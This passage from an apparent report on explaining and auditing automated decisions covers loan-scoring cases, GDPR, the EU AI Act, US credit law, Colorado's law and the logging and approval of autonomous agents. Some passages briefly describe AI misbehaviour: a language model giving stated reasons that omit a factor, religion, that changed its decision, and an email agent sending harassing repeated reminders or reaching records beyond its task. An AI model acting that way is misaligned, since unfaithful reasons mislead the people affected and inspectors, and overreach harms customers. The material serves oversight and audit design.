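But an officer, unlike a scoring network, may notice that a debt of 20,000 looks wrong and call the applicant to check. Different officers also make different mistakes, so someone refused at one branch can try another. If a bank uses the same model at all of its branches, the model will repeat the same mistake at each one.

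In other ways, a model is easier to check than a person. An auditor can run a network on the same application twice with only the name changed, while a loan officer might notice the repetition and adjust the second answer. So the same standard of fairness can require different evidence from people and machines. The comparison also doesn't show which standard is wrong. If loan officers often give reasons that don't match their motives, a bank could check its officers more carefully instead of expecting less of its software.

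### Reasons that people can use

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends a right to explanation from institutions that have power over people. She argues that people need to know how an institution's rules apply to them so that they can plan their conduct and object if a rule is bad or misapplied.

A justification may not give them this. Suppose the lender tells the refused applicant that its model predicts repayment better than any alternative and makes equally few mistakes for men and women. This could justify using the model, but it doesn't help her discover that a clerk doubled her debt or that paying off 10,000 would get her the loan.

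Babic and colleagues maintain that a right to a justification is what really matters to people subject to automated decisions, including loan applicants. This is more plausible for Tom than for a loan applicant, because he can't do much about his age or the shortage of kidneys. But even he would want to know if the hospital had recorded his blood type wrongly. So Vredenburgh's argument is a good reason to give people explanations they can act on, though a counterfactual explanation is often enough.

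Organisations often reply that people will use such information to cheat. Cofone and Strandburg call this gaming and distinguish it from two other uses. An applicant who overstates her income, for example, may get a loan she shouldn't have. Society has reason to welcome the other two uses. An applicant who corrects a clerk's error gets a loan she should already have had, and one who pays off her debt becomes a better risk.

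They argue that disclosure leads to serious gaming only under four conditions. The criterion must be a loose stand-in for what the organisation cares about, people must be able to change how they score on it, the change must take little effort, and it must not make them any more deserving. Suppose a charity wants to hire people who are devoted to community service. If it requires five years of volunteering at ten hours a week, few people will put in 2,600 hours just to get the job. If it accepts a single ten-hour stint, many people could fake their devotion, but that criterion would be a poor one even if it were kept secret.

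### Opacity that suits the decision-maker

An organisation may also keep a system opaque because it benefits from doing so. Cofone and Strandburg describe this as a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the agent) acts on behalf of another (the principal) that can't easily check the agent's work. They regard the public as the principal whenever an organisation makes decisions that affect people's rights, because the law requires even private lenders and employers to respect public values such as non-discrimination.

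A lender loses money when a borrower defaults, but it bears little of the harm when it refuses someone who would have repaid. It therefore has an incentive to tolerate too many wrongful refusals and to resist disclosures that would expose them. It can also choose a neural network when a readable formula would do nearly as well, then cite the network's complexity as an excuse for secrecy. Cofone and Strandburg argue that outsiders can't simply accept an organisation's reasons for secrecy, though they don't claim that every secretive organisation is acting in bad faith.

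Their proposal is to let patterns of error determine how much an organisation must disclose:

1. The organisation publishes how its decisions are distributed across social groups, along with its error profile, meaning how often it wrongly refuses and wrongly approves people in each group.
2. A suspicious pattern creates a presumption that the organisation has put its own interests ahead of the public's.
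3. The organisation can rebut the presumption by justifying the pattern.
4. If it can't, it has to disclose more, in stages. When gaming or trade secrets are a real concern, the details can go to an auditor, a regulator or a court instead of the public.

The first step can reveal information about a lender without helping an applicant cheat or a competitor copy the system. The following example uses invented figures.

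| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applicants who would repay | 500 | 500 |
| Would repay, but refused | 50 | 90 |
| Would not repay, but approved | 50 | 10 |
| Total errors | 100 | 100 |
| Loans approved | 500 | 420 |

The lender is wrong about 10% of each group, so its overall accuracy looks fair. It also passes the 80% rule, because 420/500 is 0.84. Yet it refuses 18% of the people in group B who would repay, compared with 10% in group A, and approves five times as many people who would not repay from group A as from group B. Cofone and Strandburg consider this kind of disparity a strong sign of a principal-agent problem.

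Making one kind of error more often than the other can be justified. A food-aid programme, for example, might accept many mistaken payments so that it misses very few hungry families. High accuracy for every group is normally evidence against a principal-agent problem, but Cofone and Strandburg would usually still favour disclosure if no commercial interest is at stake.

The proposal depends on figures that the lender may not have for the people it refused. Cofone and Strandburg answer that an organisation that can't estimate its errors has failed a minimum standard, but can at least publish its approval rates. They also want it to disclose how it made its estimates, which would help outsiders notice a method that understates the errors.

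A fair lender could still trigger the presumption. If two groups repay at different rates, a model whose approvals are equally reliable for both will often have different error rates, as in the COMPAS dispute. This problem is less serious because the presumption leads to further questions rather than straight to a penalty. But Cofone and Strandburg set no numerical thresholds, so regulators would have to decide how large a disparity must be to trigger it.

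The proposal would let regulators demand an explanation when a system's results gave them grounds for suspicion, without requiring every organisation to explain every decision before using a system. This requirement is weaker than the second premise and easier to defend.

### An accurate mystery and an explained failure

Two extreme cases help to separate the value of an explanation from the value of a correct decision. A hypothetical lender can choose between a network that nobody can explain and a readable formula. Out of 1,000 applicants, the network misjudges about 30. The formula misjudges about 100, refusing 50 who would repay and approving 50 who wouldn't.

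Explanations could reduce the formula's errors, because people who were wrongly refused could challenge the decision. But even if all 50 of them succeeded, 50 errors would remain, since people who were wrongly given loans wouldn't appeal. If every error matters equally, explanations would hardly justify the additional harm from the formula, so the lender should choose the network, provided that it has tested the network on the people it will serve and that the 30 errors don't fall mainly on one group.

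The result changes if the gap in accuracy is small, as Rudin argues it usually is for data of this kind. Suppose the network makes 90 errors instead of 30. If 20 of the people the formula wrongly refuses win their appeals, its errors fall from 100 to 80, making it the better choice. People the network refuses could appeal too, but without an explanation they would find it harder to know what to challenge.

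Babic and colleagues imagine the opposite case, a simple, public rule for allocating organs that weighs all the accepted medical factors properly but reduces a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Everyone can understand this rule, and understanding it gives people a reason not to trust it. A full explanation therefore isn't enough to make using a system responsible.

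Transparency also helps in this example, because patients can read the rule about sports cars and object to it. If a network had learned the same preference, an auditor would probably find it only if they thought to test the colour of patients' cars. A hospital that publishes a bad rule and then corrects it behaves more responsibly than one that never discovers what its network is doing.

How much this matters depends on the harm an undiscovered fault could do. If the email agent sends a payment reminder to someone who has already paid, the company can apologise. A low measured error rate may justify using the agent for reminders, even though nobody can explain its choices. The same error rate wouldn't justify letting it send medical records, because the company can't undo a disclosure.

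### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Organisations often give a more practical reason for wanting explanations. They plan to have a person check the system's output and expect an explanation to help that person notice mistakes.

In a randomised study published in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 457 US hospital clinicians. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. For some patients they also saw an AI model's predictions, and randomly chosen clinicians saw explanations with them. The explanations highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model. Some predictions came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased.

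| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from a baseline of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model, no explanation | +2.9 percentage points |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

The biased model made clinicians much less accurate, and the explanations didn't reliably protect them. The difference of about two points between the last two rows could easily be due to chance. The clinicians relied too much on the model, even when the highlighted areas could have warned them that something was wrong. The study used written cases, so it doesn't show how the same clinicians would behave with real patients and more time.

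A readable model may not help people catch its mistakes. In 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues reported experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Some could see how a simple model worked, while others saw only its inputs and predictions. People who saw the workings of a model with few inputs were better at predicting its output. But seeing a model's workings made people worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

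Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments on people working with AI in a 2024 meta-analysis. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to this result. The average covers many tasks and kinds of explanation, so some explanations may still help with some tasks.

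An explanation can even improve overall accuracy while making a person worse at catching errors. In an invented example, a system gives a reviewer 100 yes-or-no recommendations, 90 of them right and 10 wrong. Explanations make all the recommendations more persuasive:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations that the reviewer accepts | 81 of 90 | 88 of 90 |
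| Wrong recommendations that the reviewer rejects | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Correct final decisions | 86 | 90 |

With explanations, the reviewer misses 8 of the system's 10 mistakes instead of 5, but an organisation that measured only correct decisions would conclude that explanations had improved its oversight. An organisation that employs reviewers to catch errors should measure how many wrong recommendations they reject, if necessary by adding known mistakes to the recommendations they review.

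In a 2021 study of 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that designs that made people think for themselves, for instance by having them decide before they saw the AI's advice, reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. Participants gave the most effective designs the lowest ratings, so an organisation that chooses tools based on what staff like may choose less effective ones.

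Reviewers also need evidence that doesn't come from the system. If the lender's reviewer sees only that a debt of 20,000 took six points off the applicant's score, the refusal will look correct. A reviewer who also has the applicant's loan statement can see that she owes only 10,000.

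## What the law requires

Laws on automated decisions generally treat explanation and audit as separate duties owed to different people. A lender may have to give a refused applicant a reason, and may also have to give records and access to an inspector, an official with legal power to examine its conduct. Some laws impose only one of these duties. New York City's hiring law requires a yearly audit but doesn't entitle a rejected candidate to an explanation. US credit law entitles a refused applicant to a reason even if the lender has never been audited.

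### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that affects them significantly. An organisation can still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Under Article 15(1)(h), the person can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

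A lender whose software refuses applicants without any human involvement is a standard example. It can't avoid these rules by buying its scores from a credit agency. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the EU's highest court held in the 2023 *SCHUFA* case that an agency's score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

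Neither article contains the word "explanation", which appears only in the regulation's preamble, so for years lawyers disagreed about whether people had a right to one. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that they do. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The agency told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. Yet the score it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

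A court in Vienna appointed an expert to determine what the agency had to disclose to her. The expert said the agency had to give her at least her personal data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this, the expert also wanted the agency to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

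The Court of Justice set a less technical standard. The agency must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, concisely and in plain language, so that she can understand which of her data it used and contest the result. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the calculation would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, the kind that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017 with the GDPR in mind.

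The judgment is relevant to the second conditional, that nobody can explain a decision without an interpretable model. The Court held that complexity doesn't relieve an organisation of its duty to explain, but it didn't require the organisation to use an interpretable model. Publishing such a model may not be enough to meet that duty. The three-term loan formula is probably simple enough to send to an applicant with her figures, but a formula with 130 terms probably isn't, even if it is readable.

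The words "actually applied" also legally require the explanation to be faithful. If the agency's real assessment of CK differed from the one it described to her, it must explain how it reached the real one. Explaining some other calculation would break the law, even if the explanation were plausible and she understood it well.

The loan applicant's problem is a wrong input, which she can find from the lender's records without an explanation of the decision. The opening words of Article 15 entitle her to the personal data that the lender holds about her, and the Court distinguished this from the right to an explanation. She can ask for her file, see a debt of 20,000 where she owes 10,000, and have the lender correct it.

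### Trade secrets and the inspector's access

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied people access to information about themselves when access would reveal a trade secret. The Court ruled that a country can't decide in advance, for every case, whether to deny access. A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on each side and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies when an explanation would reveal other people's data.

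The authority can see far more than the applicant can. Article 58 of the GDPR gives it access to all personal data and other information it needs for its work, and its staff have a duty of secrecy. Suppose the second lender, which uses a neural network, tells the applicant that it would have approved her with 10,000 less debt. She can't test this, but the authority can ask the lender to run the network with the lower debt and share the result.

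The two duties overlap here, because the inspector is auditing an explanation. CK's case shows why someone should, because the Vienna court worried that companies could send out false explanations if nobody could verify them. The Court of Justice didn't give the applicant a general right to enough material to verify the explanation herself, so authorities and courts have to do much of the checking. CK's dispute shows how discouragingly long this can take. An Austrian court found in her favour in October 2019, but the agency gave her nothing further, and the Court of Justice didn't answer the Vienna court's questions until more than five years after that ruling.

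### Logs, oversight and explanations in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems much as other laws regulate machinery. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk, including assessing people's creditworthiness. The Act divides the duties between the system's provider and its deployer, which for credit assessments is the lender.

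| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | A system that automatically logs events relevant to finding risks and monitoring its operation | Provider, deployer and inspectors |
| 13 | Provider | A system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output, with instructions that cover its accuracy, its limits and how to read the logs | Deployer |
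| 14 | Provider, in the design | A system that people can oversee, override and stop | The people who oversee it |
| 19 | Provider | Keeping the logs it controls for at least six months | Inspectors |
| 26 | Deployer | Competent overseers, at least six months' retention of the logs it controls, and notice to people about whom the system helps make decisions | Overseers, inspectors and the people affected |
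| 86 | Deployer | An explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements | The person affected |

Article 13 requires the provider to be transparent to the lender. The applicant can't use it to demand anything, including an explanation. The lender must be able to interpret the system's *output*, for instance by knowing what a score of 7 means and for which applicants the score is unreliable. A lender may know this even if nobody can follow how the network produces the score, though how much transparency is "sufficient" under the article is open to argument.

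Article 12 is vague about what a log must contain. It lists specific fields only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. For a credit system, the log must cover events relevant to certain purposes, so it could still have the problem Nian and colleagues described, where a single missing field makes a rule impossible to check. A provider could argue that a log of times, versions and scores is enough, but an inspector looking into the applicant's complaint would also need the debt figure the clerk entered.

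The minimum retention period may also be too short. If the applicant first complains eight months after the refusal, a deployer that kept its logs only that long will have deleted them. Banks and other regulated financial institutions must keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires, so they may have to keep them longer.

Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, disregard it when necessary and stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. The article doesn't require them to understand how the model works. But a lender that only gives its reviewers an explanation of each score may not achieve much, since explanations didn't reliably protect the hospital clinicians in Jabbour's study from a biased model.

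Article 74 lets the authorities that enforce the Act demand full access to the provider's documentation and to the data it used to train and test the system. They can demand source code only if they need it to assess compliance and have exhausted other tests or found them insufficient. The Act's drafters therefore expected that authorities could often assess compliance without reading the source code, which fits the evidence on outcome audits.

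Article 86 fills a gap in the GDPR. If a loan officer reads the network's score, considers the file and then refuses the applicant, the lender can argue that the decision wasn't "solely" automated and that Article 22 doesn't apply. Article 86 covers decisions that a person makes based on a high-risk system's output, if they significantly affect someone who considers the effect harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already give her the same right to an explanation. The explanation she gets is fairly modest, because the lender can describe the system's role and the main elements of the decision without saying how the network turned her figures into a score.

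The Act may also treat the two lenders differently. It defines an AI system partly by the system's capacity to infer how to produce outputs, and the preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. If the first lender's staff chose the weights in the loan formula by hand, the formula is probably not an AI system under the Act, so none of these articles would apply to it. The second lender would have to comply with all of them, even though its network produces identical scores. The GDPR covers both lenders because it applies to automated processing of any kind.

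### The European dates after the Omnibus

Most of these duties don't apply yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for the uses in Annex III, but the EU postponed it through a regulation known as the AI Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026. High-risk systems used for credit assessment and employment now have until 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. For high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

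An applicant would be unwise to count on Article 86 before December 2027, because it depends on the high-risk classification. Someone might argue that it applies sooner, since it is in a different chapter from the other articles in the table.

High-risk systems that were already on the market may stay outside the rules for longer, because the Act gives them a grace period that generally lasts until their design changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the Omnibus clarified who can benefit from this period. The second lender could benefit by putting its network into use in November 2027 and then leaving the design unchanged.

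For now, the European applicant has to rely on the GDPR. The GDPR could change too, because the package that produced the AI Omnibus also contains proposed amendments to it. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes these as still under negotiation.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The United States has no general right to an explanation of automated decisions, but it has had one for credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant its specific principal reasons or tell her how to request them. The lender can't just say that she failed its internal standards or that her score was too low. The reasons must also be faithful, meaning that they accurately describe factors the lender considered.

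The official commentary on Regulation B accepts more than one way to choose the principal reasons from a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants or for those who just passed. Suppose that, in the loan example, applicants who just passed tend to earn well and borrow heavily.

| | Income | Debt | Years in work | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
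| The refused applicant's points | 10 | −6 | 3 | 7 |
| Average for all applicants | 12 | −3 | 5 | 14 |
| Her shortfall against all applicants | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Average for those who just passed | 14 | −6 | 2 | 10 |
| Her shortfall against those who just passed | 4 | 0 | −1 | 3 |

The first method gives her debt as the main reason for the refusal, while the second gives her income as the only reason. The lender may use either method, so it could lawfully send her a notice that doesn't mention debt, and she would have no reason to check the one figure that the clerk got wrong. The formula is readable, so this weakness comes not from the model but from the law, which allows different reference groups. Shanklin and colleagues favour references close to the pass mark for such notices, but in this case that choice gives the less useful answer.

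Under the commentary, a lender also needn't describe how or why a factor counted against an applicant. She might therefore read "income insufficient" and never learn how much more she would have needed. European law probably requires more, since the Court of Justice expects an explanation that lets her contest the decision.

In May 2022, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2022) announced that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing an applicant even when they use complex algorithms. It published this view in a circular, a type of guidance for the agencies that enforce consumer law. The law firm Greenberg Traurig explained at the time that a lender couldn't excuse itself by saying that its model prevented it from identifying the reasons. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (CFPB, 2023) then covered lenders that tick the nearest reason on the bureau's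 sample form. They couldn't rely on the form if its reasons didn't accurately describe why they had refused the applicant.

The bureau withdrew both circulars, along with dozens of other guidance documents, in a notice dated 12 May 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". It gave general reasons, including a policy of issuing guidance only where it is necessary and reduces the burden on companies. The bureau also claimed that in many instances its guidance had conflicted with the text of the statutes, but it didn't single out either circular for that criticism.

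The withdrawal didn't change the Act or Regulation B, and neither contains an exception for complex models. The argument in the 2022 circular is therefore as good as before, though it is no longer official guidance. Enforcement has probably weakened more than the duty itself. The bureau said it would cut its enforcement to what statutes require and wouldn't prioritise action against companies that depart from the withdrawn guidance. But other federal agencies also supervise lenders, and applicants can sue under the Act themselves.

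Regulation B also generally requires a lender to keep a consumer's application, the information used to evaluate it and a copy of the notice for 25 months. An examiner who compares the application with the figures that went into the score could find the clerk's mistake, whatever reason the notice gave.

### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado is the clearest example of lawmakers separating the two duties, because it kept much of one and dropped much of the other. In 2024 it passed the first comprehensive state AI statute in the US, then replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The old law would have required a risk management programme, yearly impact assessments and reports to the attorney general when a company discovered discrimination. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) lists all three among the duties the new law leaves out.

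The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), concentrates on what an organisation owes the person affected. It applies to decisions from 1 January 2027 in areas such as lending, employment, housing and health care, when the output of an automated tool has more than a trivial influence on the result. Unlike the AI Act, it doesn't depend on whether the tool infers anything, so it probably covers the hand-written loan formula as well as the network. A lender that refuses someone must do the following:

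- Within 30 days, describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language, and explain how she can find out more, including the tool's name, its version and the sources of her data.
- If she asks, tell her how to correct wrong data.
- If she asks, offer a review by a person with authority to change the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The law is unusually specific about the review. The reviewer must have training, must not simply defer to the tool and must consider relevant primary evidence that is available. For the refused applicant, this evidence could include her loan statement, which would reveal the mistake even if the lender's file looked consistent. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the output, but the law doesn't require anyone to disclose source code or model weights for this purpose. The law therefore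 requires some explanation of the output, but not an interpretable model.

The applicant can have her recorded debt corrected but not her score, because the law excludes predictions and scores from the right to correction. The lender can withhold trade secrets if it tells her it has done so. In the EU, it would first have to show them to an authority or court. A lender that sends a federal credit notice needn't send another if the federal notice also meets Colorado's requirements.

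Describing the tool's role does not give the reason for the decision, and the attorney general's rules were meant to fill in the details. The draft of August 2026 would have required organisations to give the principal reasons "with specificity", according to the employment law firm Ogletree Deakins. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* adds that a general reference to "internal policies" would not have been enough. This standard closely resembles the federal credit rule.

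The state revised the draft in October and adopted final rules in November, but enforcement may come later than January. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI company xAI has challenged the law in federal court and has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask for an injunction. Under a court order, the attorney general can't enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on that request.

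Colorado's new law gives inspectors less to examine than the old law would have. Lenders must keep records showing that they complied, and must keep them for at least three years. These records may include version numbers and change logs. The new law does not require lenders to test whether they approve men and women at different rates.

Illinois and California have audit laws from 2026, but these concern AI developers rather than individual decisions. An audit of a developer might find a fault that affects thousands of applicants, but it wouldn't tell any of them why a lender refused their application.

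### The refused applicant and the opaque model

The applicant's most useful right depends on where she lives. The table assumes that each law is in force and covers her lender.

| Law | What she can demand | Would this expose the mistyped debt? | What an inspector can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Her data, an explanation, and human intervention if the decision was automated | Yes, if she checks her data | All the information the authority needs |
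| AI Act | An explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements | Possibly, if the lender states the amount | Logs, documentation and data, with source code as a last resort |
| US credit law | The specific principal reasons | Possibly, but the notice may not mention debt | The application, the information used and the notice |
| Colorado | A description of the tool's role, correction of her data and, usually, a human review | Yes, if she checks her data or the reviewer checks her loan statement | Records that show compliance |

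None of these laws prohibits the second lender's network just because nobody can follow how it works. In the EU, the lender could tell the applicant which data it used and that she would have got the loan with 10,000 less debt or 15,000 more income. It could give the inspector its logs, its test results and the means to run the network. This would probably satisfy both duties, although the Court of Justice said only that a national court *could* accept this kind of explanation.

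The American notice is harder to produce. The methods in the commentary assume that each factor has its own points, and a network doesn't assign any. The commentary also accepts other methods if their results are substantially similar. Shapley values are an obvious candidate because, for the loan formula, they exactly match the shortfalls against all applicants. But when a network's inputs interact, there may be no separate points to match, and Shanklin and colleagues showed that a Shapley ranking can omit the factors an applicant would gain most from correcting. A lender with such a network can fill in the form but may struggle to prove that it has named the principal reasons.

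A language model that reads applications and writes its own reasons poses a greater risk, because those reasons can omit a factor that changed the decision, as happened with religion in tests by Arcuschin and colleagues. A lender that copied such reasons into its notices could unknowingly give inaccurate ones. The applicant could not tell, and an inspector who read only her file would find a complete record and a sensible explanation. The inspector would have to run paired applications through the model to find the problem.

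## Autonomous agents in organisations

Laws on credit and hiring mostly concern one decision about one person. An agent may take dozens of actions before anyone sees a result, and each may be harmless on its own. Suppose a company tells its email agent to chase an unpaid invoice, and the agent sends the customer twelve reminders in one day. Each reminder is polite, accurate and lawful, but together they may amount to harassment. An auditor who samples single emails will miss the pattern, as will an automatic check of individual tool calls.

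Small error rates also add up over many steps. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its mistakes are independent, and any one mistake spoils the task. It completes a 20-step task correctly with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Testing single steps would show 99% reliability, though the agent fails almost one task in five. Real agents sometimes notice and repair their mistakes, but one early misreading can cause errors in every later step, so an auditor has to test whole tasks.

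### Who authorised the action

Authority passes from the employee to the agent and from the agent to its tools. Suppose the agent's own login gives access to all 10,000 customer records, while the employee is allowed to open only the 800 in her region, and her task involves 40 of those. If the agent uses its own login, she can reach 9,200 records through it that she isn't allowed to open. If it uses her login, it can open 760 records it doesn't need for the task, and all its actions will appear in the log under her name.

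The second *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes a better arrangement, which the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online logins, calls "on-behalf-of" delegation. The agent proves who it is and what someone has permitted it to do, and it remains identifiable as an agent. For this task, its credential would open 40 records and name both the employee and the agent. The log would then contain the complete chain from tool to agent to employee that Nian and colleagues ask for.

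Some agents keep running after the employee who authorised them has logged off, so the company has to decide whether their permission expires. Others start helper agents that exist too briefly to have permanent logins. A credential shows only what an agent was allowed to access, so auditors cannot tell from it whether the agent used a record for something the employee never asked for.

Records of what an agent did, like authority over it, are split among several parties. The provider knows which version of the model answered, and may hold a full reasoning trace that it doesn't show to customers. The company has the instructions, the tool calls and the approvals. If the agent sent an email, the mail service has the delivery record and the recipient has the email. An investigator can match these records only if they share a piece of information, such as a request number that both the provider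 and the company store. A company that rents its model should therefore log that number with every call, and agree in its contract how long the provider will keep its records. When several agents work together, Bengio and colleagues make whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents responsible for keeping the records consistent.

### One reminder from instruction to complaint

On Monday, an employee tells the email agent to remind every customer whose invoice is more than 30 days overdue. One of these customers had already paid the previous Friday. The agent reads her record and drafts a reminder, which a second employee approves. The agent sends it, and the customer complains.

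| Step | What must be visible | What someone must explain, and to whom | What an auditor can check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Its exact wording, who gave it and when, the agent's standing instructions and the model version | The purpose of the task, to the approver | Whether the employee had authority to give the task |
| Choice of customers | The search the agent ran and the list it got back | Why this customer is on the list, to the approver | Whether the same search on the saved data gives the same list |
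| Reading the record | The fields the agent opened and what they contained at that moment | Why the task needed those fields, to the company's privacy staff | Whether the agent stayed within its permission |
| Draft | Every version, including any that a check blocked | Where each factual claim comes from, to the approver | Whether the claims match the record |
| Approval | Who approved which text, when, and what the screen displayed | Why the approver accepted it, to a manager | Whether the approved text is the text the agent sent |
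| Sending | The recipient, the time and the mail service's confirmation | Nothing more, unless something goes wrong | Whether the company's log matches the mail service's |
| Complaint | The complaint and the company's reply | What went wrong and what the company will do, to the customer | Whether a rerun with one thing changed gives a different result |

The saved contents of the record are the main evidence of where the error occurred. If they show the invoice as unpaid, the payment hadn't reached the database and the fault lies with the accounts system. If they show Friday's payment, the agent had the right information and didn't use it. If the instruction said "everyone we invoiced in August", the agent followed it.

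Only the second case leaves a question about the model. The company could rerun the task with the payment date in another format and see whether the agent still sends the reminder. The customer only needs to know that the company has her money and that the reminders will stop.

### What guidance asks of developers and deployers

More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the Singapore Consensus, including staff of AI developers, government institutes and universities. Its companion report on agents sets out ten principles. Under the third, auditability, authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a run and after it. The duties fall on two main groups:

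- Developers build logging that captures inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces, including plans the agent rejected. They also give users a way to inspect what the agent did for them.
- Deployers fit the logging to their own use, protect the logs against tampering, and set up alerts so that the logs help them respond to incidents.

The companion report treats legibility and human oversight as separate principles from auditability, so its definition of auditability doesn't require anyone to understand the model. Under that definition, developers should capture how retrieved information influenced the agent's decisions, but they would have to rerun the agent to establish this because a log can't show it. The list of what developers should capture also omits approvals.

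Bengio and colleagues say that regulators and standards bodies are converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and comprehensive, though the passages they quote support a weaker conclusion. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logs, and a Chinese standards committee wants operators to keep logs of system and user activity, but neither quotation mentions tampering. Calls for tamper-evident logs come mostly from companies such as IBM, whose framework ties each action to a cryptographic chain of evidence. Google adds that the logs themselves need protection because they can contain sensitive inputs.

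Singapore's government announced guidance for agents, the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, on 22 January 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Singapore debuts world’s first governance framework for agentic AI*. Mondaq's *Singapore's Framework for Agentic AI Systems* explains that organisations should limit each agent's autonomy and tools, for instance by making it follow a set procedure instead of letting it plan every step. The email agent could follow a procedure that checks for new payments immediately before sending.

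Conventus Law's *Singapore introduces new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* explains that compliance with the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, even when a third party supplies them. The company therefore can't pass responsibility for its emails to the model's provider. Cai Yinzhou, a member of parliament, asked whether the government would make requirements mandatory for high-consequence uses. MDDI, Singapore's digital ministry, replied by pointing to the framework and its call for designated oversight roles.

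The American and Chinese initiatives that Bengio and colleagues describe focus particularly on agent identity. The US standards institute NIST launched an initiative on agent standards in 2026, and a US cybersecurity centre wants organisations to work out how identification and authorisation apply to agents. A 2026 guide from the Cyberspace Administration of China calls for a central register where people can look up an agent's developer, declared capabilities and compliance certificates. Such a register could help a customer find out whose agent had written to her, but she would still need the company's log to learn why the agent had done so.

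### What developers disclose

The *2025 AI Agent Index*, published by Leon Staufer and colleagues in February 2026, examines 30 prominent agents. The developers of 25 disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no public information about third-party testing. For many of the agents sold to companies, public documents did not make clear whether customers could monitor individual runs.

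The index measures what developers publish, so a developer with excellent private logs could still score poorly. Neither the index nor Nian and colleagues' review of published tools shows whether a company could reconstruct what its own agent did on a given day.

A company can test whether its logs are complete enough by picking 20 finished tasks at random and asking someone who wasn't involved to reconstruct each one from the log. If she succeeds with 17, the rate is 85%, though with so few tasks the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 97%. The three failures would be more useful than the percentage, because they would show which fields were missing from the log.

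### When approval by a person adds control

Approval adds control if the approver can see what would make the action wrong and can stop it in time. Suppose an approval screen shows only "Send reminders to 40 customers?" The approver can judge whether it is a good time to send reminders, but not whether any of the customers has already paid. If the screen also showed each customer's latest payments, taken directly from the accounts system, she could catch the mistake. A summary written by the agent might not help, because an agent that had misread a payment date would probably repeat the error.

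The approver also needs time. If the agent sends 500 emails a day and each takes a minute to check, the checking takes 8 hours and 20 minutes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five of the 500 break a rule:

| | Brief look at every email | Careful look at selected emails |
|---|---|---|
| Emails the approver reads | 500 | 25 |
| Time for each | 10 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Total time | 83 minutes | 75 minutes |
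| Bad emails among those she reads | 5 | 4 |
| Bad emails she stops | 1 | 3 |

The company might select emails that have attachments or go to an address it has never used. The approver then stops more bad emails in less time, but one bad email goes out unread. The benefit depends on how well the selection works, so the company should also check a random sample of the emails it didn't select.

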